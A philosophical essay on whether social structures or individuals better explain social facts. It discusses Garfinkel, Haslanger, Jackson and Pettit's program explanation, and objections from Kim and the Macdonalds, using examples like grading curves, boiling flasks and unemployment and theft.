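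These comparisons depend on how firmly the structure fixes the positions. The teacher's curve allows one A whatever the students do, but the number of jobs in a city can change in response to what workers do. An employer may expand when she can find trained staff, and a trained worker may start a business. Suppose 1,000 people take a course and all find jobs, and employers create 400 extra jobs as a result. Then only 600 trainees have taken jobs that other people would have had, and training individuals has lowered the unemployment rate. Whether a labour market works more like a curve or an ordinary exam is a question for economists, which Garfinkel's analysis of questions can't settle.

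### Positions and the people who fill them

Haslanger develops Garfinkel's argument with an example. She imagines stuffing a dog treat into a hole in a ball and throwing the ball, which rolls down a hill into a gully. It is much easier to explain how the treat got there by saying that it was in a ball that rolled into the gully than by tracing its path through the air and then down the hill, about an inch above the ground. The explanation that mentions the ball is also more stable, since it would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or if the wind had been stronger. And it is more useful to someone who wants to keep the treat out of the gully, because it shows that she can do this by stopping the ball.

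If she had thrown a handful of loose treats, the fact that one of them belonged to the handful would explain little or nothing about where it landed. A handful is an aggregate, whereas the ball and treat form a structured whole whose parts constrain one another. A different structure would have had a different effect. If she had put the treat inside a cube, it probably would not have reached the gully.

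This distinction separates Garfinkel's two examples. The 50 foxes are an aggregate. They hunt independently, and their number matters because each adds a little to the rabbit's risk. The example therefore supports explanation by higher-level properties in general, but it has little to do with structure. The students' grades do constrain one another, and so do jobs when their number is limited. An argument for explanation by social structure in particular needs cases like these.

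Haslanger also distinguishes a position in a structure, which she calls a node, from whoever occupies it. She takes the distinction from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who compares it to the difference between an office and an officeholder. "The present vice-president is cleverer than the last one" is about two people, while "the vice-president presides over the Senate" is about the office. When we explain what happens to somebody as the occupier of a node, most of the person's other features are irrelevant. It doesn't matter whether the treat was bacon or beef, or what Mary had for breakfast.

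Suppose a couple with a new baby decide that one of them must leave work to look after it. He earns $50,000 a year and she earns $45,000, so she leaves. Their salaries and their wish to lose as little money as possible explain why she left rather than he. But this woman's preferences do little to explain why, in couples like this one, it is usually the mother who leaves. If women generally earn less than the men they live with, another couple in the same position would probably make the same choice for the same reason. On Haslanger's approach, we explain the woman's choice by her position in this arrangement of work, pay and childcare, and we can then ask why the arrangement exists.

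Individual choices may also be part of the answer to that further question. If employers expect mothers to leave, they may promote fewer women, which would help keep women's pay lower. Each couple's choice would then be a response to the pay gap and also help maintain it. This doesn't weaken the structural explanation of the woman's choice, but it means the structure might not last if enough couples chose differently.

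Stability favours the structural explanation when the structure is hard to change and the occupants of its positions are easy to replace. But if Mary is so much better than her classmates that she would get an A under any reasonable grading scheme, her ability explains her A with or without the curve, and is the more stable explanation. Haslanger offers her general proposal cautiously, as a hypothesis that explaining how the structure works may be the best first step.

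### Can individualists answer the structural question?

Garfinkel's examples show that two questions can sound alike and need different answers. An individualist such as Elster could accept this and still answer each question with facts about individuals. To test this reply, we can explain all 50 grades one at a time. Mary got an A because her paper was the best, the student who came second got a B because hers was the second best, and so on. Together these explanations account for every grade, so they may also seem to fully explain why there was only one A.

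But each explanation works only because of the curve. Writing the second-best paper in the class explains a student's B only if the teacher gives an A to just the best paper. If we know only the quality of the 50 papers, we can't work out how many As there were. So a full explanation has to include the curve, however much we know about the students.

It does not follow that the explanation must cite something over and above individuals. In the example meant to show the limits of individual explanation, there was only one A because the teacher, an individual, decided to award only one. Elster asks for exactly this kind of explanation, in which a social pattern results from someone's choice.

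Fred Dretske, as Haslanger reports, distinguished a triggering cause, which makes a process happen now, from a structuring cause, which makes the process have one result rather than another. When Mary hands in her paper, she triggers the process that ends in her grade. The teacher's decision weeks earlier structured that process so that the best paper would get an A and the next best a B. Both events are ordinary earlier causes of the grade, like the burner under the flask of water, so neither programs for it. If we follow Garfinkel in calling the curve a structure, some structural explanations are causal explanations of a familiar kind, and we don't need Jackson and Pettit's model to make sense of them.

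A defender of Garfinkel could reply that the decision settled the grades only because the teacher made it. If a stranger had decided that the class should get one A, the decision would have had no effect. The teacher's authority depends on the university, which appoints her and records the grades she submits. The individualist may answer that this authority, too, consists in what people do and expect of one another. Administrators enter the grades, students accept them and employers take notice of them.

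The disagreement is now largely about what counts as a fact about individuals. People's beliefs, desires and abilities, taken one person at a time, do not explain why there was only one A. Facts about individuals can explain it if they also include who has authority over whom, who works for whom and how many jobs there are, but only because they then include the structure. Elster took this broader view in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), where he allowed that some properties of individuals, such as being powerful, are relational. An individualist who accepts this has not refuted Garfinkel's claim that explanations by personal qualities presuppose a structure.

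Garfinkel can still object to the amount of detail. A full list of relations in the city would include which of 90,000 people works for which employer. Someone who wants to know why 10,000 people are out of work needs to know about the shortage of jobs, and most of the list is as irrelevant as the identity of the fox. This objection is about which description explains better, and it gives no reason to think that a city contains anything besides people, their surroundings and the relations among them.

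### Comparing societies

The Belgian philosophers Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel made a more limited claim in *Can We Dispense with Structural Explanations of Social Facts?* (2002). They distinguish explaining a plain fact from explaining a contrast, and they sort contrasts into three kinds:

| Kind | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P-contrast (between properties) | Why does *a* have property P rather than P′? | Why does this city have a high theft rate rather than a low one? |
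| O-contrast (between objects) | Why does *a* have P while *b* has P′? | Why does this city have a high theft rate while the next city has a low one? |
| T-contrast (between times) | Why does *a* have P at one time and P′ at another? | Why is the city's theft rate high this year when it was low two years ago? |

Weber and Van Bouwel argue that for all three kinds of contrast between social facts, structural explanations are more efficient than explanations in terms of individuals. Suppose our city had 2,600 thefts last year and a neighbouring city of the same size had 2,000. To explain the difference by individual motives, we could interview every thief in both cities about up to 4,600 thefts. But most of the motives, such as debts, drink and grudges, would turn up in both cities and so could not explain the difference. If unemployment is 10% in our city and 4% in the other, and the cities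 are otherwise alike, the gap in unemployment may be enough to explain the gap in thefts.

The condition that the cities are otherwise alike is hard to meet. They may also differ in the age of their residents or in how willing people are to report thefts, and two cities are too few to separate these causes. If one gang committed the extra 600 thefts, the quickest way to explain the difference would be to describe the gang. Weber and Van Bouwel are right that we need only cite what differs between the cases, but that may be a fact about a few individuals rather than about social structure.

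Explicit comparisons also make a structural claim easier to test. If explanations hold only relative to a contrast class, a theorist can defend a weak one by changing the class. Suppose a theorist explains high wages in one country by its strong unions, and a critic points to a country with equally strong unions and low wages. The theorist could reply that he never meant to compare the two. An O-contrast names the second country from the start, so he can't avoid the comparison.

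Weber and Van Bouwel hold that the better explanation of a plain fact depends on the inquirer's interests. Garfinkel would say that a why-question about a plain fact always involves some contrast, even if nobody states it. A historian who asks how one riot began may want the sequence of events that led from an arrest to a broken window, and individuals will appear at every step. A minister who asks about the same riot may want to know whether another is likely next summer, and would do better to look at the housing shortage or how the police patrol the district. Weber and Van Bouwel think this pluralism about explanation is compatible with ontological individualism, the view that societies consist only of individuals and their relations.

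## Can structural and individual explanations of the same event both be good?

Garfinkel reconciled structural and individual explanations by giving them different questions to answer. Jackson and Pettit wanted to show that both can be good answers to the same question. If a historian and a sociologist both ask why thefts rose in a city, one can cite the thieves' motives and the other the rise in unemployment. Each answer contains information about the causes that the other lacks. Jackson and Pettit defended this view, explanatory ecumenism, against Elster in 1992.

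### Two kinds of detail

Elster values detail for its own sake, but Jackson and Pettit distinguish two ways an explanation can be more detailed. It has a closer grain if it includes more of the steps between cause and effect, and a smaller grain if it describes smaller units.

Suppose we explain a theft by saying that a man lost his job in March. We can give the explanation a closer grain by adding that his savings ran out in May, he missed the rent in June and he stole a bicycle in July. Every step concerns the same man, so the units are no smaller. Now suppose we explain a city's thefts by its unemployment rate on 1 March. If we replace the rate with a list of the 10,000 people who had no job that day, the units are smaller, but the cause is no closer in time to the thefts.

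An explanation can be more detailed because it gives more steps (close grain) or because it describes smaller units (small grain), and people can want one without the other. An economist who traces the effect of interest rates on prices month by month wants close grain but may have no interest in any particular shopper. Explanatory individualism is a preference for small grain, since it concerns the size of the units.

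Both kinds of detail help us check an explanation. If the man stole the bicycle in February, he did not steal it because he lost his job in March. If the interviews with the thieves show that none of them had lost a job or knew anyone who had, the rise in unemployment probably had nothing to do with the thefts. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, because Elster makes the stronger claim that the more detailed explanation is better in itself, even when nobody doubts the less detailed one.

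### The individualist's argument

Facts about individuals fix facts about society, as the joblessness of particular people fixes the unemployment rate. Jackson and Pettit accept this, and an individualist might think that it wins the argument:

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history.
2. An explanation that cites smaller units always gives better information about that history, because the smaller units fix the larger ones.
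3. Therefore, other things being equal, an explanation that cites smaller units is always better.

Jackson and Pettit accept the first step, which the philosopher David Lewis had defended in the 1980s. They reject the second step, although they agree that the smaller units fix the larger ones. We can work out from the list of 10,000 people that unemployment is 10%, but we can't tell from the list alone whether there would have been as many thefts if 10,000 other people had been out of work. That is also information about the causal history of the thefts, because it concerns how easily the history could have gone differently and still ended the same way.

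### Comparative and contrastive information

Comparative information, as Jackson and Pettit call it, describes what the actual history has in common with other possible histories that end in the same kind of event. Contrastive information describes what sets the actual history apart from those others. The temperature of the water in the cracked flask is comparative information, and the path of the molecule that broke the glass is contrastive.

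The idea is older than the program model. Jackson and Pettit cite Montesquieu's 1734 book on the rise and decline of the Romans. He thought that if the loss of one battle ruined a state, some general cause must have made it liable to fall after a single battle. That general cause is common to all the ways the state might have fallen, while the course of the battle distinguishes the fall that happened from the others.

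Jackson and Pettit use "contrastive" in a different sense from the one found in discussions of Garfinkel. Garfinkel was interested in contrasts between outcomes, such as the rabbit's death and its survival, and he thought that the size of the fox population explained that contrast. Jackson and Pettit contrast the actual history with other histories that may have the same outcome, and the individual explanation supplies this contrastive information. An account of the 17th fox is contrastive in their sense because it distinguishes the rabbit's being killed by that fox from its being killed by another. For them, the size of the fox population gives comparative information, even though it answers Garfinkel's question of why the rabbit died rather than survived.

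We can apply the distinction to unemployment and crime with some imaginary numbers. Unemployment in a city of 100,000 workers rises from 4% to 10%, so 6,000 more people are out of work. Suppose that each of them independently has a 10% chance of committing one theft that he or she would not otherwise have committed. We should expect 600 extra thefts, with a standard deviation of

√(6,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 23.

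The number of extra thefts will almost certainly be between 530 and 670, whichever 6,000 people lose their jobs. The rise in unemployment therefore programs for a rise in thefts of about this size. But it doesn't program for any particular person's theft, since each of the 6,000 will probably steal nothing. To explain why one man stole and his neighbour didn't, we need contrastive information, such as that the neighbour had a brother who lent him the rent.

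This result depends on everybody having the same chance of stealing. Suppose instead that half of the city's workers are older people with savings, who have a 1% chance, and half are young tenants, who have a 19% chance. We should still expect about 600 extra thefts if the job losses fall evenly on the two groups, but only 60 if they all fall on the older workers, and 1,140 if they all fall on the young tenants. The rate of unemployment programs for a large rise in thefts only if job losses of this size would normally reach many young tenants. Otherwise, we should cite the rate of unemployment among young tenants. This is still a higher-level property, though we may have to study individuals to find out that it is the right one to cite.

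Jackson and Pettit give a similar account of urbanization and the decline of religious practice. As a country's people move to its cities, fewer of them go to church. One man stops because he has to work on Sundays. A woman stops because her new neighbours don't notice whether she goes, and her sister stops because the nearest church of her denomination is an hour away. These reasons are contrastive information, since they show which of many possible routes led each person to stop. The explanation by urbanization is comparative, since it implies that if these people had stayed in their villages and others had moved, the others would have stopped going for similar reasons, and practice would have declined by about as much.

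Whether moving to a city makes people less religious depends on the country. Pentecostal churches, for example, have grown quickly in the cities of Brazil and Nigeria. According to the University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline*, researchers had expected secularization to depend on complicated local conditions, but it may be more similar across the world than they thought. We would expect such similarity if some large-scale change programs for the decline. That change might be urbanization, but it could also be rising incomes or longer schooling, which tend to come with urbanization. The world as a whole could still become more religious for a time, according to the same article, because the less developed countries are more religious and their populations are growing faster. The world's average could therefore rise even if every country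 became less religious.

Comparative information can also justify an explanation that leaves out the intermediate steps. Suppose a landlord who wants to empty a building raises the rent, and the tenants leave. If they had paid, he would have turned off the heating, and they would have left in the winter. A week-by-week account of the rent demands explains how they came to leave, but knowing the landlord's aim lets us see that they would have left anyway. His aim is an ordinary earlier cause of the rent increase, so it doesn't program for their departure. Ordinary causes, as well as programming properties, can therefore provide comparative information, and ecumenism about close grain doesn't need the program model.

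Ross (2023) asks what, if anything, justifies giving priority to either social structure or individual choice when we explain patterns of health, behaviour or economic life. Jackson and Pettit answer that nothing justifies this in general, because each kind of explanation provides information that the other lacks. Which one we want depends on what we are trying to find out.

### What individualists and collectivists can keep

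Jackson and Pettit's *Structural Explanation in Social Theory* (1992) describes what each side in the dispute gets right. Their examples of social facts include the higher status of the rich, the worldwide fall in the number of smokers, Australia's lower crime rate compared with America's, and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Daniel Little's *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* quotes their view that such facts hold largely because of what people believe and desire, what they do as a result, and what follows from their actions.

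This concedes to individualists that facts about individuals are more fundamental than social facts. Jackson and Pettit also agree with them that people are autonomous, meaning that social forces do not override their ability to choose. This autonomy is compatible with the claim that a rise in unemployment ensures a rise in thefts. Nobody in the imaginary city has to steal, and if one of the 600 thieves had resisted, there would have been 599 extra thefts. The rise in unemployment makes a large number of thefts nearly certain only because, of 6,000 people in this position, about a tenth will choose to steal.

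Jackson and Pettit also agree in part with collectivists, who think that social structure determines what happens. They accept that individuals often make little difference to the course of history, and that it is often best to study a society from the top down. They also reject the milder individualist view that structural explanations are acceptable but explanations in terms of individuals are always more interesting.

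The word "often" matters, as two of their examples show. No single smoker made much difference to the worldwide fall in smoking. But a small group of leaders decided to withdraw from Afghanistan, and earlier Soviet leaders had kept the army there. To explain the withdrawal by the cost of the war, we would need reason to think that most of the people who might have led the country in the late 1980s would also have withdrawn. If only Mikhail Gorbachev would have done so, the cost of the war doesn't program for the withdrawal, and a good explanation has to mention him. Ecumenism allows that structural and individual explanations can both be good, but it doesn't imply that every event has a good explanation of each kind.

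This dispute is about how people relate to the structures they live in. Jackson and Pettit keep it separate from the dispute between atomists and holists, which is about whether a person could have thoughts at all without other people. Little suggests Descartes as an example of an atomist, because Descartes tried to work out what he could know by himself. A holist might say that we need a shared language to form concepts and still think that individuals' choices explain the course of history.

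Little objects that Jackson and Pettit conflate two questions within the second dispute, namely whether people are free in the face of social structure and whether individual or structural explanations come first. He thinks only the question about explanation matters much to sociologists. The theft example supports him, because the calculation would be the same whether or not the 6,000 people chose freely, as long as a tenth of them stole.

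### What someone who knew everything would learn

An individualist might say that comparative information is valuable only because we know so little. Someone who knew every fact about individuals, or about molecules, might learn nothing from a program explanation. Philosophers have examined this possibility most closely in a debate about morality.

In the 1980s, Gilbert Harman and Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed about whether moral facts explain anything. Harman thought we can explain people's actions and moral judgements without them. As a Cornell realist, Sturgeon took moral properties to be natural properties that cannot be reduced to others, and he thought they do explain things. For example, a dictator's depravity might explain his cruelty. In 2003, Alexander Miller considered whether program explanation could help Sturgeon. If depravity can consist in many different combinations of motives,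 and nearly all of them would have led the dictator to do cruel things, then his depravity programs for his cruelty. Miller concluded that this doesn't help, because someone with no limits on what they could know would not need the moral explanation.

Mark Nelson, in *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007), replied with the example of the boiling flask. Suppose that molecules x, y and z crack the glass, but that it would have cracked even if they had not struck it. We can ask why it would still have cracked. Someone who knows every fact about the molecules knows that u, v and w were next in line to strike. That explains why the flask would have cracked because of u, v and w, and it follows logically that it would have cracked. But Nelson argues that explaining something does not explain everything that follows from it. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 follows logically from any statement, and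 nobody can explain it by citing molecules. So even someone who knew everything about the molecules might have no explanation of why the flask would still have cracked. The boiling explains this because, given the laws of physics and the strength of the glass, it guarantees that some molecules or other will strike hard enough.

Nelson is right about the logic, but the arithmetic example is very different from the flask. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 has nothing to do with molecules, whereas we get from "the flask would have cracked because of u, v and w" to "the flask would have cracked" just by leaving out a detail. If a stone explains why the kitchen window broke, it seems also to explain why a window broke.

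The debate then turned to counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different (Field 2010, *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety*). Field sides with Miller and argues that we don't need program explanation to explain why the flask would still have cracked if molecules x, y and z had not struck the glass, because the truth of a counterfactual depends on the context. When we suppose that x, y and z had not struck, we usually leave the other molecules where they were, so u, v and w strike next. The context settles which situation we are considering, and what happens in it depends on the facts about molecules. Paul Bloomfield objected in 2009 that context-sensitivity doesn't make program explanation unnecessary. Field replies that someone who knew everything about the molecules would also know the relevant features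 of the context.

Miller and Field have a good case about any single counterfactual, but the temperature is relevant to a great many at once. The physicist who works through the arrangements of molecules one at a time would have to cite the temperature to explain why nearly all of them end in a crack, and so would someone who knew everything. That person would already know that the water was boiling, so they would need the program explanation even though they would learn no new fact from it.

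Nelson credits Todd Buras with a further argument. If the program explanation is indispensable for the flask, where temperature is closely tied to the motion of molecules, it should be even more so in morality, where the levels are less closely tied and the higher one is more likely to contain information that the lower one lacks. But a looser tie also makes it harder to show that the higher-level property ensures anything. We can calculate how often boiling water will break a bond of a given strength, but we have no similar calculation for depravity and only rough estimates for unemployment.

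The dispute matters more for morality than for social science. Harman and Miller wanted to know whether we have reason to believe in moral properties, and if a perfect explainer could do without them, that may be a reason to doubt that they exist. But nobody doubts that cities have unemployment rates, so Jackson and Pettit only need to show that citing the rate gives us information we would not get from the thieves' motives. This could be true even if someone who knew everything could work it out another way.

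### Small or merely particular?

Jackson and Pettit's argument faces a more serious difficulty, because it runs together the small and the particular. Their individual explanations cite particular people, such as the man who owed rent. Their structural explanations say that there would have been some thieves or other, whoever they were. But the size of the units is one thing, and whether we mention particular ones is another. We can separate them in the theft example:

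| | Cites particular cases | Says "some or other" |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | This man stole a bicycle because he had lost his job and owed rent. | Some people who lose their wages and cannot pay the rent will steal, whoever they are. |
| **Society** | Unemployment in this city rose from 4% to 10% when the cannery closed. | Some large employer or other was bound to close, and unemployment would have risen. |

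Jackson and Pettit compare the kind of explanation in the top left of the table with an explanation by the unemployment rate, and so overlook the kind in the top right. Many social scientists who prefer individual explanations use that kind. In 1968, for example, the American economist Gary Becker published a model in which a person commits a crime if he or she expects to gain more from it than from spending the time in other ways. The model is about individuals in general, and it implies that crime becomes more attractive to people who lose their wages. It therefore gives comparative information, which was supposed to be the special contribution of structural explanation. When economists apply such models to subjects that other social sciences study, critics call this economics imperialism. The Finnish philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki had this practice in mind when he challenged and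 revised Jackson and Pettit's ecumenism in *Explanatory Ecumenism and Economics Imperialism* (2002).

The distinction between the small and the particular helps Elster. Few individualists want details about every thief, and an individualist who looks for general patterns in how people respond to losing a job can accept everything Jackson and Pettit say about the value of comparative information. Philosophers seem to agree that it is good for an explanation to be abstract, but in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Clarke argues that they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind, each valuable for different reasons. So even if an explanation is better for not naming particular people, it doesn't follow that it is better for not being about individuals at all.

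Jackson and Pettit could answer that a statement about "some people or other" is already about a higher-level property. To say that some 10,000 of the city's 100,000 workers have no job is to state its unemployment rate. On this reply, Becker's explanation is itself a program explanation. The city has the property that some people in it stand to gain by stealing, and this property ensures that particular people will have motives to steal. The reply keeps the program model intact, but it reduces ecumenism to the claim that general and particular explanations can both be good, which an individualist need not deny.

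To defend structural explanation against this kind of individualist, we need information that general claims about individuals leave out. Becker's model describes how people respond to losing their jobs, but to know how many lose them, we also need to know how many jobs the city has and who competes for them. Garfinkel's curve and Haslanger's ball illustrate the same point, since the effect on each member depends on how the members fit together. Jackson and Pettit's distinction between comparative and contrastive information does not provide this argument, because it applies equally to a boiling flask, which has nothing like an office or institution.

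### Are the structures only correlations?

Little reaches a similar conclusion from a sociological perspective. He finds that *Structural Explanation in Social Theory* gives almost no account of social structure. Its examples are nearly always correlations, such as those between poverty and delinquency or between economic growth and urbanization, and it doesn't discuss institutions, organizations or systems of norms. Little thinks social structures have their own causal powers, which sociologists of organizations study.

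Little's example is the breakdown of Southwest Airlines in December 2022, when the company cancelled thousands of flights, at a possible cost of a billion dollars. An airline has to match aircraft and crews to airports and working hours. Insiders and unions had warned for years that Southwest's software was inadequate, but the company, whose executives were under pressure to report good quarterly revenues, put off replacing it. Little thinks this explains the breakdown by features of the organization, and does so far more realistically than the program model.

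The charge that structural explanations report only correlations is partly unfair. Ice-cream sales rise with drownings but don't program for them, because buying ice cream doesn't produce drownings. Still, a correlation between unemployment and crime doesn't show that unemployment programs for crime, and Cantor and Land's hypothesis that unemployment also lowers crime makes that claim harder to establish. Little is right that Jackson and Pettit need to say more about how the individuals in their social examples come to act as they do.

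The program model also applies to part of the Southwest case. The airline's system could not reassign crews quickly after a large disruption. Such a system might have failed through any of many combinations of stranded pilots and grounded aircraft, so this weakness gives us comparative information about the breakdown. But the company's decision to put off the new software was an ordinary earlier cause, like the teacher's decision to grade on a curve. The model doesn't cover that decision, and it isn't a theory of how organizations make decisions or keep working.

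Little's own illustration of the model blurs the same distinction. He compares a programming property to a long drought that makes a forest fire likely, whichever spark starts it. Citing the drought gives comparative information, but the drought makes a fire likely by drying out the wood, and dry wood combines with a spark to produce a fire. By Jackson and Pettit's test, nothing prevents the drought from being efficacious, so it is an ordinary cause of the fire. Many social conditions called structural, such as a history of police abuse before a riot, may be causes like the drought. If so, individualists can't dismiss them as causally idle, and we don't need the program model to explain why they matter.

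Little's remaining objection is that Jackson and Pettit give structures no active power. They would have to accept this point, at least for the properties to which their test applies. On their view, the unemployment rate produces nothing, however much we learn from citing it. Mariam Thalos, in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998), argues that their account therefore makes no important progress on the problem it was meant to solve, how the social sciences can have a legitimate place alongside physics. Ecumenism doesn't answer her, because it is a claim about information, and a property can be a good source of information about causes without being a cause itself.

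## Do programming properties do any causal work?

Jaegwon Kim thought the program model gives higher-level properties no causal work to do. According to Demeter, he granted them only "informational relevance", meaning that we can learn from them about lower-level causes. Jackson and Pettit think the unemployment rate belongs in a causal explanation of the thefts, so they need to show that it does more than indicate that causes are present.

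### Idle properties

Kim's causal inheritance principle is his reason for thinking that higher-level properties can do nothing more. When a realizer makes a higher-level property present, that property's powers on that occasion are the realizer's powers, or some of them. On this view, if a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit can move its arm, that is because the pattern of firing that realizes the intention can move it. If a different pattern realizes the same intention tomorrow, the intention will have that pattern's powers instead, and it will still have none of its own.

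Jackson and Pettit concede even more, since they think the intention does not inherit the pattern's efficacy. They can also agree with Kim that a true explanation has to correspond to something in the world and not only to what people find enlightening. But Kim requires a causal connection between the events the explanation cites. Jackson and Pettit require only that the property ensures the presence of some cause or other, which is just as much a fact about the world.

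Kim's requirement seems to rule out explanations that almost everyone accepts. Suppose a man goes on holiday, his neighbour forgets to water his fern, and the fern dies. Her failure to water it did not produce anything, since the cells died because they lost water to the air. Kim could say that citing her failure only gives us information about the drying of the cells. But then gardeners, engineers and courts rely on many explanations that have merely informational relevance, and it is less damaging to say the same of explanations that cite the unemployment rate.

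Information about causes isn't always enough to explain an effect, though. A falling barometer is evidence that the air pressure is dropping and that a storm is likely, but it doesn't explain the storm. Low pressure causes the barometer's reading, and we could make the needle fall by tampering with the barometer, without changing the weather. The motion of water's molecules, by contrast, realizes the water's temperature rather than causing it, and we can't raise the temperature without making the molecules move faster. Pettit's requirement that a programming property involve its realizers non-causally therefore excludes the barometer. Kim's phrase "informational relevance" obscures the difference between causing and realizing.

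Boström, Leonhard and Steinmetz doubt that the model can always exclude such cases. In *Playing Pong with the Mind?* (2016), they apply it to the computer game Pong, in which a ball seems to bounce off a paddle on a screen. They argue that the model counts the relationship between the events as causal, even though it is intuitively epiphenomenal, meaning that the earlier event does not bring about the later one. They conclude that the model either doesn't apply to the mind, leads to reductive physicalism, or is compatible with the view that mental states cause nothing.

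The case depends on what we mean by the ball's hitting the paddle. If we mean a pattern of light, the computer's internal state causes it, as low pressure causes the barometer reading. The game would go on with the screen switched off. The pattern therefore fails Pettit's first condition. If we mean that the ball and the paddle have the same position in the game, the computer's internal state realizes that fact. The hit then programs for the bounce, but it also seems right to say that the ball bounced because it hit the paddle, as long as nobody thinks that two solid objects collided. Jackson and Pettit would have to accept that their model is compatible with the view that mental properties produce nothing, because they hold that view.

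Many people will still find the view hard to accept about their own minds. A woman who decides to apologize to her brother, and does so, may be dismayed to hear that her decision only ensured that some neural activity would produce the apology. Jackson and Pettit can reply that the neural activity does not compete with her decision, because it is what her decision consisted in on that occasion. But this raises the question of why the decision and the neural activity are not the same event.

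### One event or two?

In *Beyond Program Explanation*, Cynthia and Graham Macdonald argue that Pettit has no good answer to this question. An instance of a property is a particular case of something having that property. If the woman's decision and the neural activity are separate instances, they say, the decision can ensure the neural activity only by causing it or helping to cause it. The decision would then be a cause, which the model was supposed to avoid. If there is only one instance, it is clear why the decision never occurs without some neural activity. But the decision and the activity are then the same event, so they are equally efficacious, and there is no reason to say that one merely programs for the other.

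A defender of Pettit can answer the part of this objection about separate instances. A box that is coloured must be some particular colour. Its being coloured ensures this without causing it, because being coloured simply is being red, or blue, or some other colour. The Macdonalds agree that one property can ensure another in this way. But they think the best explanation of the link is that the box's being coloured and its being red are a single instance, a view Pettit seems to reject.

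The Macdonalds also object to Pettit's appeal to design. It would be an enormous coincidence if all the neural states that can realize a belief happened to lead to the same sort of action. Pettit's answer is that evolution, and perhaps culture, designed creatures to work this way. The Macdonalds reply that natural selection favours properties because of their effects, so if selection favoured creatures with beliefs, beliefs must have had effects.

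Design can have a causal history even if the relation it sets up isn't causal. If a locksmith cuts a brass key and a steel key to the same pattern, his work explains why either will open the door, but the pattern doesn't cause a key to be made of brass or steel. Natural selection can also favor beliefs that aren't efficacious in Jackson and Pettit's strict sense. Creatures with beliefs must leave more offspring than creatures without them, and that could be true even if neural states produced every action. Jackson and Pettit already say that nearly all explanations outside basic physics are program explanations, and they can count evolutionary explanations among them.

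### Causes with many properties

The Macdonalds base their own view on an account of events that Kim helped to develop. An event is an object's having a property at a time, so we can write it as [x, P, t]. For Jones's running at noon yesterday, x is Jones, P is the property of running and t is noon yesterday. These three are essential to the event, but they are not parts that compose it. The account says when two descriptions pick out the same event:

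[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

The property of thinking of Vienna is distinct from any neural property, so it seems that a woman's thinking of Vienna should be distinct from any neural event. Kim drew this conclusion. The Macdonalds avoid it by distinguishing the property that makes an event the event it is from its other properties. On their view, a neural property makes the woman's event what it is, and the event is also a thought of Vienna because it has that neural character. The thought and the neural event are therefore the same event, so if the neural event makes her reach for a guidebook, the thought does too.

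Their reply to Kim relies on the same distinction. They accept that on any one occasion the thought and the neural event have the same powers, since they are the same event. It doesn't follow that the two properties have the same powers in general, because other instances of the mental property will be instances of other neural properties. A woman pays a bill because she intends to. She would not have paid without that intention, but she might well have paid without that exact pattern of neural firing, because another pattern could have realized the intention.

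This removes the competition between mental and physical causes. But if every property of an efficacious event counts as efficacious because the event is, then the greenness of the alarm that wakes a sleeper is efficacious too. The Macdonalds accept this because they apply "efficacious" to events, however we describe them. Jackson and Pettit apply it to the properties in virtue of which an effect occurs. In their sense, the Macdonalds have not yet shown that the intention is any more efficacious than the greenness.

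To separate the intention from the greenness, the Macdonalds need an account of causal relevance. They hold that a property is relevant only if it belongs to a general pattern in nature, such as a law, that suits the type of effect. They imagine a window that shatters when a rock weighing more than 5 lb hits it, and someone throws a 7 lb rock. The rock's weighing over 5 lb helps to explain the shattering, but its weighing over 2 lb does not, even though the two properties have the same instance. A 3 lb rock also weighs over 2 lb, and it would have left the window intact.

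This test is very close to Pettit's. A property passes if other instances of it would also have brought about the effect, which distinguishes a programming property from an arbitrary property of the cause. So even if the intention and the neural event are identical, we still need something like programming to say why the intention explains the reach. The two views can be combined, and the Macdonalds note that, a few pages before setting out his conditions, Pettit himself seems to accept that a mental state is identical with the state that realizes it on a given occasion.

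Pettit mainly objects that the Macdonalds' view makes a belief relevant only because it is a neural state, not because it is a belief. The rock example answers this objection, since the Macdonalds do not say that a property is relevant whenever its instance is efficacious. Pettit has a better reply in cases where the cause is only part of the realizer.

### When the cause is part of the realizer

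A flask holding 180 grams of water contains about 6 × 10^24 molecules. All of them contribute to the water's temperature, but the blow that breaks a bond in the glass comes from only one. The water's being at boiling point therefore cannot be the same event as that blow, just as a football match cannot be the same event as one of its goals. So identifying the higher-level event with its realizer, the motion of all the molecules, does not identify it with the cause of the crack.

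The Macdonalds could say that the whole motion of the water caused the crack because one part of it did, just as we sometimes say that a battle killed a soldier whom one bullet hit. But the motion of the water together with the motion of the coffee in a cup next door also includes the blow, and nobody would cite that larger event to explain the crack. The water's motion is the right whole to cite because it would almost certainly have included some such blow whatever the details. Pettit calls this relation programming.

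The unemployment rate is like the temperature in this respect. When 6,000 people lose their jobs and 600 of them steal, each theft follows from one person's loss of a job. The rise in unemployment consists of all 6,000 losses and is not identical with any one of them. Sometimes, however, people's joblessness has a joint effect. If the city's insurance fund can pay 8,000 claims and 10,000 people claim, their joblessness together exhausts the fund. Here the realizer as a whole is the cause, and the Macdonalds' view fits well. That view also fits a single person's intentions better than it fits most explanations of crime by unemployment.

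The woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth are in the same brain state, but only the woman has a belief about H2O. Her surroundings are part of what realizes her belief, though the part that moves her arm is in her head. The Macdonalds can still say that her brain event is a belief about water, just as a man can be an uncle because his sister has had a child. But the event's neural properties alone do not make it a belief about water, so the physical properties on which its content depends must include its relations to rivers and lakes.

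### What counts as a cause?

Another of the Macdonalds' objections does not depend on how we count events. Pettit presents his model as compatible with most theories of causation, but *Beyond Program Explanation* points out that a programming property is a cause on some popular theories. On James Woodward's theory, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would, in some circumstances, change the second. So if a government can reduce thefts by reducing unemployment, unemployment is a cause of theft, whatever facts about individuals underlie it. The same goes for theories on which a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred.

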